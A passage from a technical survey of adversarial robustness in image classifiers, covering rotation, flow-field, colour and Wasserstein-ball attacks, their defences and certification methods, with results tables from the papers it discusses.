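| Random augmentation | 99.5% → 95.8% | 90.0% → 58.9% | 66.0% → 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 99.5% → 97.3% | 91.3% → 69.2% | 76.1% → 52.8% |

Augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST. On ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by ten points and raised accuracy under the grid by less than two, while worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under the grid by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy.

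A classifier can also vote at test time by applying several random transformations to the submitted image, with rotations of at most 15° and shifts of at most 5%, and returning the most common label. With both worst-of-10 training and voting, the best accuracies under the grid search were 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Voting doesn't help every network, and it lowered the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. It also makes the output random, so an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new set of random transformations each time.

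Training against L-infinity attacks gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST it made the network more vulnerable to shifts. Under shifts alone, the L-infinity-trained network kept 34.1% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network, while under rotations alone both stayed near 71%. For some simple data distributions, L-infinity robustness provably conflicts with robustness to rotations and shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues added L-infinity perturbations to rotations and shifts, the loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the two separate losses.

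The networks did not fail only because rotation cut off part of the object. On a black canvas large enough to lose nothing, the grid still reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 91.8% to 6.6% and that of an ImageNet network from 73.6% to 15.4%. Padding does affect how well defences work, so a robustness figure for rotations is incomplete without the padding rule. A CIFAR-10 network trained with black padding had 59.9% accuracy under a grid with black padding and 40.6% under one with mirrored padding. Training on a random mixture of both gave 57.0% and 52.6%.

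All of these networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into separate square patches, so even a small shift changes the content of every patch. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this makes transformers more fragile. It used 1,000 ImageNet images and a finer grid of 9 × 9 × 31 combinations, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 30°. Transformers with patches of 16 × 16 pixels did about as well as convolutional networks of comparable size, and those with patches of 32 × 32 did clearly worse. Both kinds of network remained vulnerable to shifts and rotations.

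### Smooth flow fields

A rotation moves the whole image by one rule. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave every pixel its own displacement. In their attack, called stAdv, each pixel p of the new image has a pair (Δuₚ, Δvₚ) that points to the place in the old image from which it takes its value, again by bilinear interpolation. A 32 × 32 image has 2,048 of these numbers. The attacker chooses them to minimise

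L_adv + τ · L_flow, with L_flow = the sum over neighbouring pixels p and q of √[(Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²].

The first term falls as the score of the attacker's target label rises relative to the other labels' scores. The second term keeps the deformation smooth by penalising neighbouring pixels that move differently. Its weight, τ, is 0.05 in the main experiments.

stAdv made ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 output the chosen wrong label in at least 98.8% of cases. Its success rate against networks trained on L-infinity attacks was between 28% and 50%, while two attacks that change pixel values stayed below 23%. This comparison favours stAdv, because the networks had been trained on changes to pixel values but not on deformations. The success rates also do not translate into robust accuracy over a definite S(x), because the smoothness term penalises uneven deformations without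 setting a limit on them.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the deformed images look natural to people. Participants saw an ImageNet-type photograph and its deformed version side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the deformed version in 47.0% of trials, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. The finding may not extend to MNIST digits, because their average displacement, by the paper's measure, was about 250 times larger than that of the photographs.

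Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, replaced the penalty with two hard limits, which do define a set:

- no pixel moves further than δ;
- the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most γ in each coordinate.

A translation has γ = 0, because all pixels move together. Ignoring the borders, a rotation by θ has γ = sin θ, or 0.5 at 30°. A set with a large δ and a small γ therefore includes substantial movements of the whole image.

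Ruoss and colleagues show that without the second limit, each pixel of a greyscale image can take any value within its own interval, independently of the others. The set is then a box like the L-infinity ball, but its intervals are wide where the image has contrast and have zero width where it has none. In a greyscale version of the white-square image with δ = 1 in each coordinate, the 80 pixels on either side of the outline could take any value from black to white, and no other pixel could change. An attacker could therefore draw an easily visible ragged pattern around the square.

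Smooth flow fields include translations in principle, but an attack may not find them. Experiments in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) suggest that flow-based attacks mostly rearrange pixels within small regions and seldom move a shape as a whole, whatever the value of τ. A network that withstands such an attack could still fail on a rotation, so it needs to be tested against both.

### Colour functions

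The same idea of one rule for all pixels works for colour. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker choose a function f from colours to colours and apply it everywhere:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), where each xᵢ is the colour of a pixel.

Two pixels with the same colour still match afterwards, which preserves outlines and shading and allows larger changes than separate noise on each pixel would. Laidlaw and Feizi allow each colour value to change by up to 0.1, or about 25/255, roughly three times the usual L-infinity radius. They define f on a lattice of colours and interpolate between the lattice points. They limit how far each lattice colour moves and require neighbouring colours to move similarly. The attack replaces the second constraint with a penalty, as in stAdv.

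They ran the attack on ordinary red, green and blue (RGB) values and in CIELUV, a colour system in which equal distances correspond to colour differences that look roughly equal to people. The CIELUV version was less visible and stronger. It reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 5.9% for the RGB version. Converting images to greyscale before classification did not help, since a network trained that way fell to 4.1%.

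The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of networks trained in different ways under the CIELUV colour attack, an L-infinity attack at 8/255, stAdv, and all three at once.

| Training | Clean | Colour | L-infinity | stAdv | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Against colour | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Against L-infinity | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
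| Against stAdv | 82.7% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 5.7% |

Training against L-infinity attacks protected better against colour changes than training against the colour attack itself. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that robustness transfers here because both attacks alter pixels in place, whereas stAdv moves them. TRADES, another training method designed for norm balls, did best in every column except clean accuracy, though its network was apparently larger than the others.

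The figures in the last column are low because combining two kinds of change can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose an image has two grey pixels, (0.5, 0.8), and the attacker may darken the whole image by up to 20% and then change each pixel by up to 0.05. Darkening gives (0.40, 0.64), and raising the first pixel gives (0.45, 0.64). The second pixel has changed by 0.16, which is more than the 0.05 allowed for separate changes, and the pixels have darkened by 10% and 20%, which uniform darkening cannot do. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that such images exist whenever the original has at least one pixel that is not too dark.

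### Certificates and interpolation

A proof of robustness has to cover every angle in the range, including those between grid points. This is difficult because interpolation makes each pixel's value follow an irregular curve as the image rotates.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which bounds this curve directly. Earlier methods bounded the rotation and the interpolation one operation at a time, and the slack accumulated. DeepG treats them as a single function of the angle, so the interpolation needs no separate error term. For each pixel, it finds a straight line below the curve in three steps.

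1. Sample some angles, compute the pixel's value at each, and fit the closest line that is nowhere above these values.
2. Bound how far the curve can dip below the line between the samples. If the gap between them changes at a rate of at most L, then over an interval of width w it falls at most Lw/2 below its value at the midpoint. Splitting the interval tightens the bound.
3. Lower the line by that amount.

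For one pixel of an MNIST digit rotated by up to 45°, five sampled angles gave the lower line 1.07 − 0.90θ, with θ in radians. This line is too high at 45°, where it gives 0.36 but the pixel's true value is about 0.30. The second step bounded the error at 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, which lowered the line to 0.97 − 0.90θ. The same procedure gives a line above the curve. A separate verifier then checks the network on every image whose pixels all lie between their two lines. That set includes images that no rotation produces, so the proof is conservative.

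DeepG was slow, so *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's iterative steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The best line in the first step always touches at least one sampled point, so the program can solve for the best line through each point and keep the best of these. The paper compares the methods on rotations of the first 100 test images.

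| Network and range | Clean accuracy | Method | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | DeepG | 98% | 210.7 |
| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | Super-DeepG | 98% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74% | DeepG | 65% | 2,389.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74% | Super-DeepG | 65% | 7.6 |

Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Sampling fewer angles reduced the last figure to 1.9 seconds without reducing the number of certified images.

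The width of the pieces into which a method divides the range matters a lot, because a curve is closer to a straight line over a short interval. With pieces of 6° instead of 1°, Super-DeepG certified 86% on MNIST. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds the curves with several line segments instead of one, and certifies 91% with 6° pieces, but takes 28.3 seconds per image. FGV, the method of *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), uses simple intervals and extremely narrow pieces. It certified at most 23% on the CIFAR-10 network in the table. On a network trained specifically for FGV, both FGV and Super-DeepG certified 63% in about a second per image.

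Larger images remain hard to certify. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network without geometric training. These proofs cover only rotation, so they can't serve as lower bounds for Engstrom and colleagues' grid results, which combine rotation with shifts.

Ruoss and colleagues extended the linear bounds to flow fields and produced the first certificates for such sets. These bounds depend on each pixel's displacement, and γ limits how much neighbouring displacements can differ. In a toy network with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, the lower bound on the correct label's lead was −0.125 without the smoothness limit and 0.0625 with it, so only the bound with the limit certified the label.

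Randomized smoothing can also certify robustness to rotation if it classifies randomly rotated copies of the image instead of noisy ones. Its proof requires that a rotation by γ followed by one by β equal a single rotation by β + γ. Interpolation breaks this rule because rotating twice blends the pixels twice. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) fixes the proof by bounding the L2 length of the discrepancy by E. The classifier that votes on the rotated copies must then withstand any change of L2 length up to E.

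TSS, a smoothing method that Li and colleagues published in 2021, handles interpolation by sampling many angles across the range and certifying an L2 ball around each rotated image. If the balls cover every image between the samples, the whole range is safe. For the white square, with L2 balls of radius 0.5, neighbouring samples can be at most 0.13 pixels apart, so covering horizontal shifts of 3 pixels either way takes about 47 samples. The guarantee is probabilistic, as with all randomized smoothing, and *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* notes that this uncertainty may be undesirable in safety-critical uses.

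## Wasserstein balls: limits on moving pixel mass

A norm ball limits how much pixel values change, regardless of where the brightness moves. A Wasserstein ball treats brightness as mass and limits how much of it moves and how far. Wong and colleagues proposed Wasserstein balls in 2019 as perturbation sets that naturally cover translation, rotation, scaling and distortion.

Let x and x′ be two images with equal total mass, meaning that their pixel values have the same sum. A transport plan Π is a table whose entry Πᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between those two pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

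W(x, x′) = minimum over Π of Σᵢⱼ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ, subject to

- Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for all i and j;
- Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i, so that the plan accounts for all the mass in x;
- Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j, so that the result is x′.

Computing W(x, x′) is a linear program because the objective and constraints are linear in Π. The ball of radius ε contains every valid image x′ with the same mass as x and W(x, x′) ≤ ε. Wong and colleagues first divide each image by its total mass, so the radius is a share of the mass times a distance in pixels. A radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the mass by one pixel or 5% by two. In colour images, mass cannot move between colour channels.

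In the six-pixel strip from the first section, moving the mark in (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1. The grey strip with 0.5 everywhere has three times the mass, so no transport plan can produce it. A grey strip of equal mass, with 1/6 in each pixel, is at distance 11/6, or about 1.83. A radius between 1 and 1.83 therefore includes the moved mark and excludes both grey strips, which no L-infinity radius could do. However, mass can also split, so the same radius includes the strip (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), which has two half-marks and is also at distance 1.

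### A one-pixel shift and a faint step in brightness

Moving the same white square of 10 × 10 pixels one pixel to the right has a transport cost of 1. One plan moves all of the mass by one pixel. Another leaves the overlap in place and moves the left-hand column ten pixels to the right, so a tenth of the mass travels ten times as far, for the same total. No plan has a lower transport cost, because the average position of the mass moves by one pixel and cannot move further than the mass travels on average. By the same argument, a shift of t pixels has a transport cost of exactly t, as long as the whole object stays in the frame.

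Darkening the left half of a uniform mid-grey 32 × 32 pixel image by 8/255 and brightening the right half by the same amount creates a faint vertical step that lies inside the usual L-infinity ball. Each pixel on the left loses 8/127.5 of its mass, or 6.3%, so 3.1% of the total mass has to move to the right half. It travels 16 pixels on average, which gives a transport cost of about 0.50.

Both changes lie outside the ball of radius 0.1, which Wong and colleagues used for their main CIFAR-10 result. That ball contains shifts of the square by up to a tenth of a pixel, while the usual L2 ball already contains shifts of up to a fifteenth. The Wasserstein distance grows steadily with the size of a shift, but the ball covers shifts large enough to matter only at radii larger than those in use.

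Other changes fit easily within the ball. A tenth of the square's mass is ten white pixels, so at radius 0.1 the attacker can move the right-hand column out by one pixel, leaving a black gap behind it. This flips 60 values, as many as shifting the whole square does. In a mid-grey image of CIFAR-10 size, the same radius lets the attacker empty 102 of the 1,024 pixels into their neighbours, producing 102 black pixels and 102 white ones. Even a radius of 0.005 allows five black and five white pixels, a change with an L2 length of about 2.7, more than five times the usual L2 radius.

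The ball therefore contains few movements of a whole object but many local rearrangements. It limits the distance that mass travels, but not whether neighbouring pixels move in different directions. The flow-field sets of Ruoss and colleagues limit that separately.

### Projected Sinkhorn

The ball is convex, because averaging two transport plans gives a valid plan for the average of the two images. PGD is therefore a natural attack, but projecting onto the ball is hard. After a gradient step to a point w, the attacker must find the image z closest to w among those reachable from x by a plan with transport cost at most ε. This requires solving for the plan as well as z, and for a single channel of a CIFAR-10 image, the plan has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or about a million. PGD needs a new projection at every step.

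Wong and colleagues adapted the Sinkhorn iteration, a fast approximate method for transport problems. They add an entropy term to the projection:

minimise ½‖w − z‖₂² + (1/λ) Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ, where Π moves x to z at a cost of at most ε.

The new term favours plans that spread mass over many destinations, and a larger λ makes it weaker. They used λ = 1,000 on MNIST and 3,000 on CIFAR-10. With this term, the best plan has a simple form:

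Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · exp(βⱼ).

The dual variables αᵢ and βⱼ belong to the constraints on the mass leaving pixel i and arriving at pixel j. The dual variable ψ, which can't be negative, acts as a price on distance, so that a higher ψ leaves less mass on long moves. Instead of a million entries, the program now has to find two numbers per pixel and one price. It repeats three updates until they settle:

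1. Row scaling: set each αᵢ so that row i of the plan sums to xᵢ. The formula is αᵢ = log xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(βⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ − 1).
2. Column scaling: set each βⱼ so that column j sums to zⱼ = wⱼ − βⱼ/λ. Because βⱼ appears both inside and outside an exponential, the solution uses the Lambert W function, the inverse of t·eᵗ.
3. Newton step: add (Σ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ − ε) / Σ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ² to ψ. This raises the price if the plan is over budget and lowers it if the plan is under budget. If ψ would become negative, the program halves the step until it doesn't.

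The projected image is then z = w − β/λ.

To save more time, Wong and colleagues let mass move only within a window of 5 × 5 pixels around its origin. This cuts the plan for one channel from a million entries to 25,600. On CIFAR-10, the iteration then converges in 30 to 40 rounds, each taking about 0.02 seconds for 100 images. Every image found this way still belongs to the full ball, but mass can move at most two pixels horizontally and two vertically, so the attack can't shift the white square three pixels, whatever the radius. Windows of 3 × 3 pixels were clearly too small, since the attack never brought one robust MNIST network below 41% accuracy with them. All the larger windows performed about equally well.

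The attack starts with a small radius and raises it every few steps until the network makes a mistake, so a single run gives the accuracy at many radii. These are the CIFAR-10 results at radius 0.1.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7% | 3% |
| Provably robust to L-infinity changes of 2/255 | 66.3% | 61% |
| Adversarial training with projected Sinkhorn | 80.7% | 76% |

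The radius also grew from 0.01 to 0.38 during adversarial training, to avoid a network that resists attacks at one radius but fails at slightly larger ones. Fooling MNIST networks required larger radii. The attack fooled an ordinary network on 50% of images at radius 0.5 and on 94% at radius 1. Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification hardly helped.

### Dimming and clipping

The figures of 61% and 76% are upper bounds from one attack, which two papers from 2020 showed was weak. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) also found two faults in the set itself and in how the attack stayed inside it.

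Wong and colleagues divide every image by its total mass before measuring distance, so an image and a dimmed copy of it are at distance zero. When Hu and colleagues divided the pixel values of all MNIST test images by 30, the Wasserstein-trained network misclassified 86% of them. Wong and colleagues' attack did not exploit this flaw in the definition because it always restored the original mass, but a claim of robustness over the set as defined would still have been wrong.

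The other fault comes from clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, which Wong and colleagues did after each projection. In a norm ball, clipping only brings the image closer to x. In a Wasserstein ball, clipping a pixel that is too bright removes mass and raises every other pixel's share of the total, which can increase the distance from x. Wong and colleagues' attack often used less than half of its budget, so the clipped images rarely left the ball. With a stronger attack, Hu and colleagues found that clipping after the original projection put images over budget by 50% on average, and by more than 200% in some cases.

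Their corrected set contains the images x′ that satisfy W(x, x′) ≤ ε, have the same total mass as x, and have all values between 0 and 1. Read literally, the formula normalises each colour channel separately but fixes only the total mass over all three, so an image could exchange red light for an equal amount of blue without increasing W. Requiring each channel to have the same mass as in x prevents this.

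To search this set, Hu and colleagues developed a constrained Sinkhorn iteration. It adds the condition zⱼ ≤ r, where r is the value of a fully white pixel after normalisation. Each pixel gets another dual variable,

φⱼ = max(0, λ(wⱼ − r) − βⱼ),

which is zero unless the pixel would exceed the cap, and the projected image becomes z = w − (β + φ)/λ. No trimming is then necessary. The extra condition raised the time for attacking the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes. Starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous one brought it back down to 38.

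The larger gain came from the gradient step. Wong and colleagues moved every pixel by the same small amount, as FGSM does. Hu and colleagues moved each pixel in proportion to its gradient and took much larger steps, changing a single pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass. The average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network fell from 0.460 to 0.135.

In their tables, they use a different scale from Wong and colleagues. They give each colour channel a mass of 1, add up the three channels' distances, and multiply the radius by the number of pixels. A radius of 0.1 on Wong and colleagues' scale becomes 78 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it becomes about 307, assuming 1,024 pixels and equal mass in the three channels. The table shows the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained networks under both attacks.

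| Radius × number of pixels | MNIST, old attack | MNIST, new attack | CIFAR-10, old attack | CIFAR-10, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 76% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 82% | 68% |
| 20 | 100% | 85% | 82% | 58% |
| 50 | 100% | 68% | 82% | 35% |
| 100 | 94% | 39% | 82% | 20% |
| 200 | 91% | 8% | 81% | 9% |
| 500 | 83% | 1% | 80% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 1% | 77% | 0% |

At the radius where Wong and colleagues reported 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the new attack lowers accuracy to between 1% and 9%. The 100% entries for MNIST exceed the network's clean accuracy of about 97%, so those columns were probably computed on a small sample or on images the network already classified correctly. Both changes to the step contributed. At a radius of 100 on the CIFAR-10 scale, larger steps alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 55%, and following the gradient's proportions as well lowered it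 to 20%.

Hu and colleagues then trained networks against their own attack. Their CIFAR-10 network had 52% accuracy at radius 100 and 43% at 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. A ball with eight times the radius contains far more damaging images, so the constant accuracy suggests that the attack had stopped using the extra room. The 43% at large radii is therefore not good evidence of robustness.

### Exact projection and Frank-Wolfe

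Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced the weakness of the original attack to the entropy term. They set the budget to ε times the image's total mass, the same scale Wong and colleagues used, so the radii in the two papers are directly comparable.

A small calculation shows how the entropy term distorts the projection. Take one white pixel of the square, which holds 1% of the mass, and a black pixel next to it. Suppose w equals x, so the correct projection changes nothing. If b is the mass that moves to the black pixel, the projection with entropy minimises

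b² + (1/λ)[(0.01 − b) log(0.01 − b) + b log b].

With λ = 1,000 the minimum is at b ≈ 0.0011, so about 11% of the white pixel's mass moves to its neighbour. The projection blurs the image at every step, even when the attacker asks for no change.

Wu and colleagues measured the error of projected Sinkhorn on two random 20 × 20 pixel images that were 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give an image at distance 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn gave 0.437 at best. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should have stayed at 0.797, but it moved to 0.555 or closer. Raising λ further caused numerical failures. In an attack on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, the images from projected Sinkhorn were on average only 0.11 from the originals.

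Wong and colleagues observed that Wasserstein perturbations follow the outlines of the object in the image. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the blur, since the entropy term makes each pixel share its mass with its neighbours. These exchanges cancel out in flat regions, leaving visible changes at the edges. More exact attacks change only a few pixels and show no outlines.

Their dual projection drops the entropy term and searches over transport plans instead of images. The attacked image is whatever arrives under the plan, so the gradient for entry Πᵢⱼ is the loss gradient at the destination j. A gradient step turns the current plan into a table G that usually breaks the constraints. The program then finds the nearest valid plan with a single unknown, a price μ per unit of distance:

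1. Subtract μCᵢⱼ from every entry of G.
2. Replace each row i with the nearest row of non-negative numbers that sum to xᵢ. A method based on sorting does this exactly.
3. If the plan costs more than the budget, raise μ, and otherwise lower it. Each round halves the interval in which μ can lie.

About 15 rounds were enough for a precise answer. Projected Sinkhorn often took several times as many rounds.

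Their other attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection. Each step finds the plan in the set that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it. The set is convex, so every point along the way is also in the set. Finding that plan again reduces to finding a penalty on distance, and each pixel then sends its mass wherever the gain minus the penalty is highest.

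Ties are a problem, however. Suppose a single pixel holds all the mass, the gain is −1 for staying and 1 for moving by one pixel, and the budget is 0.5. The correct Lagrange multiplier is 2, which makes staying and moving equally good. The multiplier alone doesn't determine that exactly half the mass should move, and a small rounding error could move all of it and exceed the budget. Wu and colleagues solve this by adding a very weak entropy term, which replaces the all-or-nothing choice with proportions that vary smoothly.

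Neither method keeps pixel values below 1 by itself. On MNIST with a budget of 0.5, the dual projection put up to 4.1 times the brightness of white on one pixel. Wu and colleagues therefore finish with a slower projection that enforces the pixel range without losing mass. This correction makes the attack valid but weaker, and the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy at radius 0.1 rises from 42.6% to 63.4%.

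The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks. The comparison favours projected Sinkhorn because it ran without the correction that the two new attacks include. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images.

| Attack | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.005 | ImageNet, radius 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.9% | 94.8% | 72.0% |
| Projected Sinkhorn, original λ | 78.0% | 85.7% | not tested |
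| Projected Sinkhorn, best λ that ran | 58.2% | 65.6% | 38.1% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 2.2% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| PGD with dual projection | 1.4% | 3.4% | 7.0% |

On CIFAR-10, an attack using the dual projection is as effective at radius 0.005 as Wong and colleagues' attack was at 0.1, a radius twenty times as large. This is less surprising given that a radius of 0.005 is enough to turn five pixels black and five white, although it allows a shift of only 1/200 of a pixel.

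Wu and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained networks. The two columns on the right give accuracy under each attack.

| Test | Training | Projected Sinkhorn, original λ | PGD with dual projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, radius 0.5 | Ordinary | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, radius 0.5 | Against projected Sinkhorn | 86.5% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, radius 0.5 | Against Frank-Wolfe | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.005 | Ordinary | 85.7% | 3.4% |
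| CIFAR-10, radius 0.005 | Against projected Sinkhorn | 81.5% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.005 | Against Frank-Wolfe | 81.8% | 56.8% |

On MNIST at radius 0.1, training against the weak attack reduced accuracy under the dual projection to 1.1%, compared with 63.4% for the ordinary network. The trained network had learned to resist only one attack, much as networks trained with FGSM did in the L-infinity ball. Wu and colleagues' attacks also appear stronger than the one by Hu and colleagues, which left the same MNIST network with between 39% and 68% accuracy near this radius. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.005, the corresponding network had 42% accuracy under the dual projection and between 58% and 68% under Hu and colleagues' attack.

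The new attacks can fail too. Against the MNIST network trained on projected Sinkhorn, accuracy under the corrected Frank-Wolfe attack rose from 4.8% at radius 0.1 to 39.6% at radius 0.5, even though true robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius. Wu and colleagues conclude that the final correction did not work well with Frank-Wolfe for this network.

### Shifts, rotations and blur

If Wasserstein balls captured everyday changes to images, a network trained on them should cope better with shifts, rotations and blur. To test this, Hu and colleagues first measured how far such changes take an image from the original. Shifts are a percentage of the image's width, and blur size is the filter's width in pixels. The Wasserstein distances here are not multiplied by the number of pixels.

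| Change | MNIST, L2 | MNIST, Wasserstein | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, 5% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift, 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 61.6 | 2.0 |
| Shift, 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 | 82.6 | 3.7 |
| Rotation, 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| Rotation, 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation, 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 | 71.4 | 2.8 |
| Blur, 3 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| Blur, 5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
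| Blur, 7 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 31.3 | 2.2 |

The L2 column for CIFAR-10 can't refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, because several entries exceed √3,072, or about 55.4, the largest possible distance between two such images. Hu and colleagues probably measured them after standardising the colour values, a common step before classification that stretches the range. The entries can still be compared with one another, but not with an L2 radius of 0.5.

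The table supports part of the case for Wasserstein distance. When a shift grows fourfold, the Wasserstein distance grows about fourfold, while the L2 length only doubles. But even the smallest change in the table, a slight blur of an MNIST digit, has a Wasserstein distance of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is 0.8, or about 0.27 on Wong and colleagues' scale if the channels have equal mass. Every change in the table therefore lies outside the ball of radius 0.1, and far outside the ball of radius 0.005.

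The next table compares an ordinary network with the one Hu and colleagues trained against their attack.

| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift, 5% | 97.8% | 91.2% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift, 10% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift, 20% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
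| Rotation, 5° | 98.5% | 91.0% | 91.6% | 82.8% |
| Rotation, 10° | 97.7% | 88.7% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Rotation, 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3 | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, 5 | 93.1% | 75.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Blur, 7 | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

On MNIST, Wasserstein training lowered accuracy in every row except the 20% shift, where the two networks were nearly equal. On CIFAR-10 it helped a lot against blur. Hu and colleagues call this the only effective case, although their results also include a gain of 6.5 points for rotations of 20°. The test used fixed changes instead of searching for the worst one, so it provides little evidence about robustness to an attacker who can choose the angle and the shift together.

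Hu and colleagues blame the small radius at which training works. Their MNIST network had 41% accuracy under attack at a radius of about 0.5 and 14% at about 1, which is the Wasserstein distance between an image and a copy shifted by 5%. It still correctly classified 91.2% of images shifted by that amount. The network has little robustness over a ball large enough to contain these shifts, so such robustness can't explain its accuracy on them.

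A better defence would not remove the mismatch between the set and the changes, because any ball large enough for a shift also contains a great many scrambled images. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting how much the movements vary across the image:

Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ‖pⱼ − pᵢ‖² − ‖Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ(pⱼ − pᵢ)‖², where pᵢ is the position of pixel i.

This is zero for a shift, because all the mass moves by the same amount in the same direction, and positive when different parts move differently. However, the limit makes the set non-convex, so the fast projections no longer apply. Hu and colleagues left the idea to later work.

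### Certificates

Many certification methods give each pixel an interval of possible values and propagate the intervals through the network. These intervals describe an L-infinity ball exactly, but Wong and colleagues point out that they make the certificate vacuous for a Wasserstein ball. Even with a small radius, the attacker can empty any single pixel into its neighbours or fill it from them. An average colour value in a CIFAR-10 image holds 1/3,072 of the mass, so a radius of 0.00033 is enough to empty it. At radius 0.005, nearly every value can therefore fall to 0 or rise close to 1. The attacker can do this to only a few values at once, but separate intervals cannot represent that limit. Together they allow almost every possible image, and no useful classifier gives all of those the same label.

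Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, avoid intervals by using randomized smoothing with a different kind of noise. They describe a change to an image by the flows between adjacent pixels, with one number for each pair of neighbours in a row or column. A pixel's new value is its old value plus what flows in minus what flows out. Mass that moves two pixels crosses two borders, so the sum of the absolute flows counts mass times distance. If we measure distance in steps along rows and columns, the Wasserstein distance between two images is the smallest such sum among all flows that turn one image into the other.

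A Wasserstein ball thus becomes an L1 ball in the space of flows, and certificates for L1 balls already existed. Levine and Feizi add random noise from a Laplace distribution to every flow. If the leading label wins at least a share p of the noisy copies, no change within the radius

ρ = (σ/4) · ln(p/(1 − p))

can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The formula already includes a factor of √2 for converting from steps along rows and columns to the straight-line distances that Wong and colleagues use. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 0.0115.

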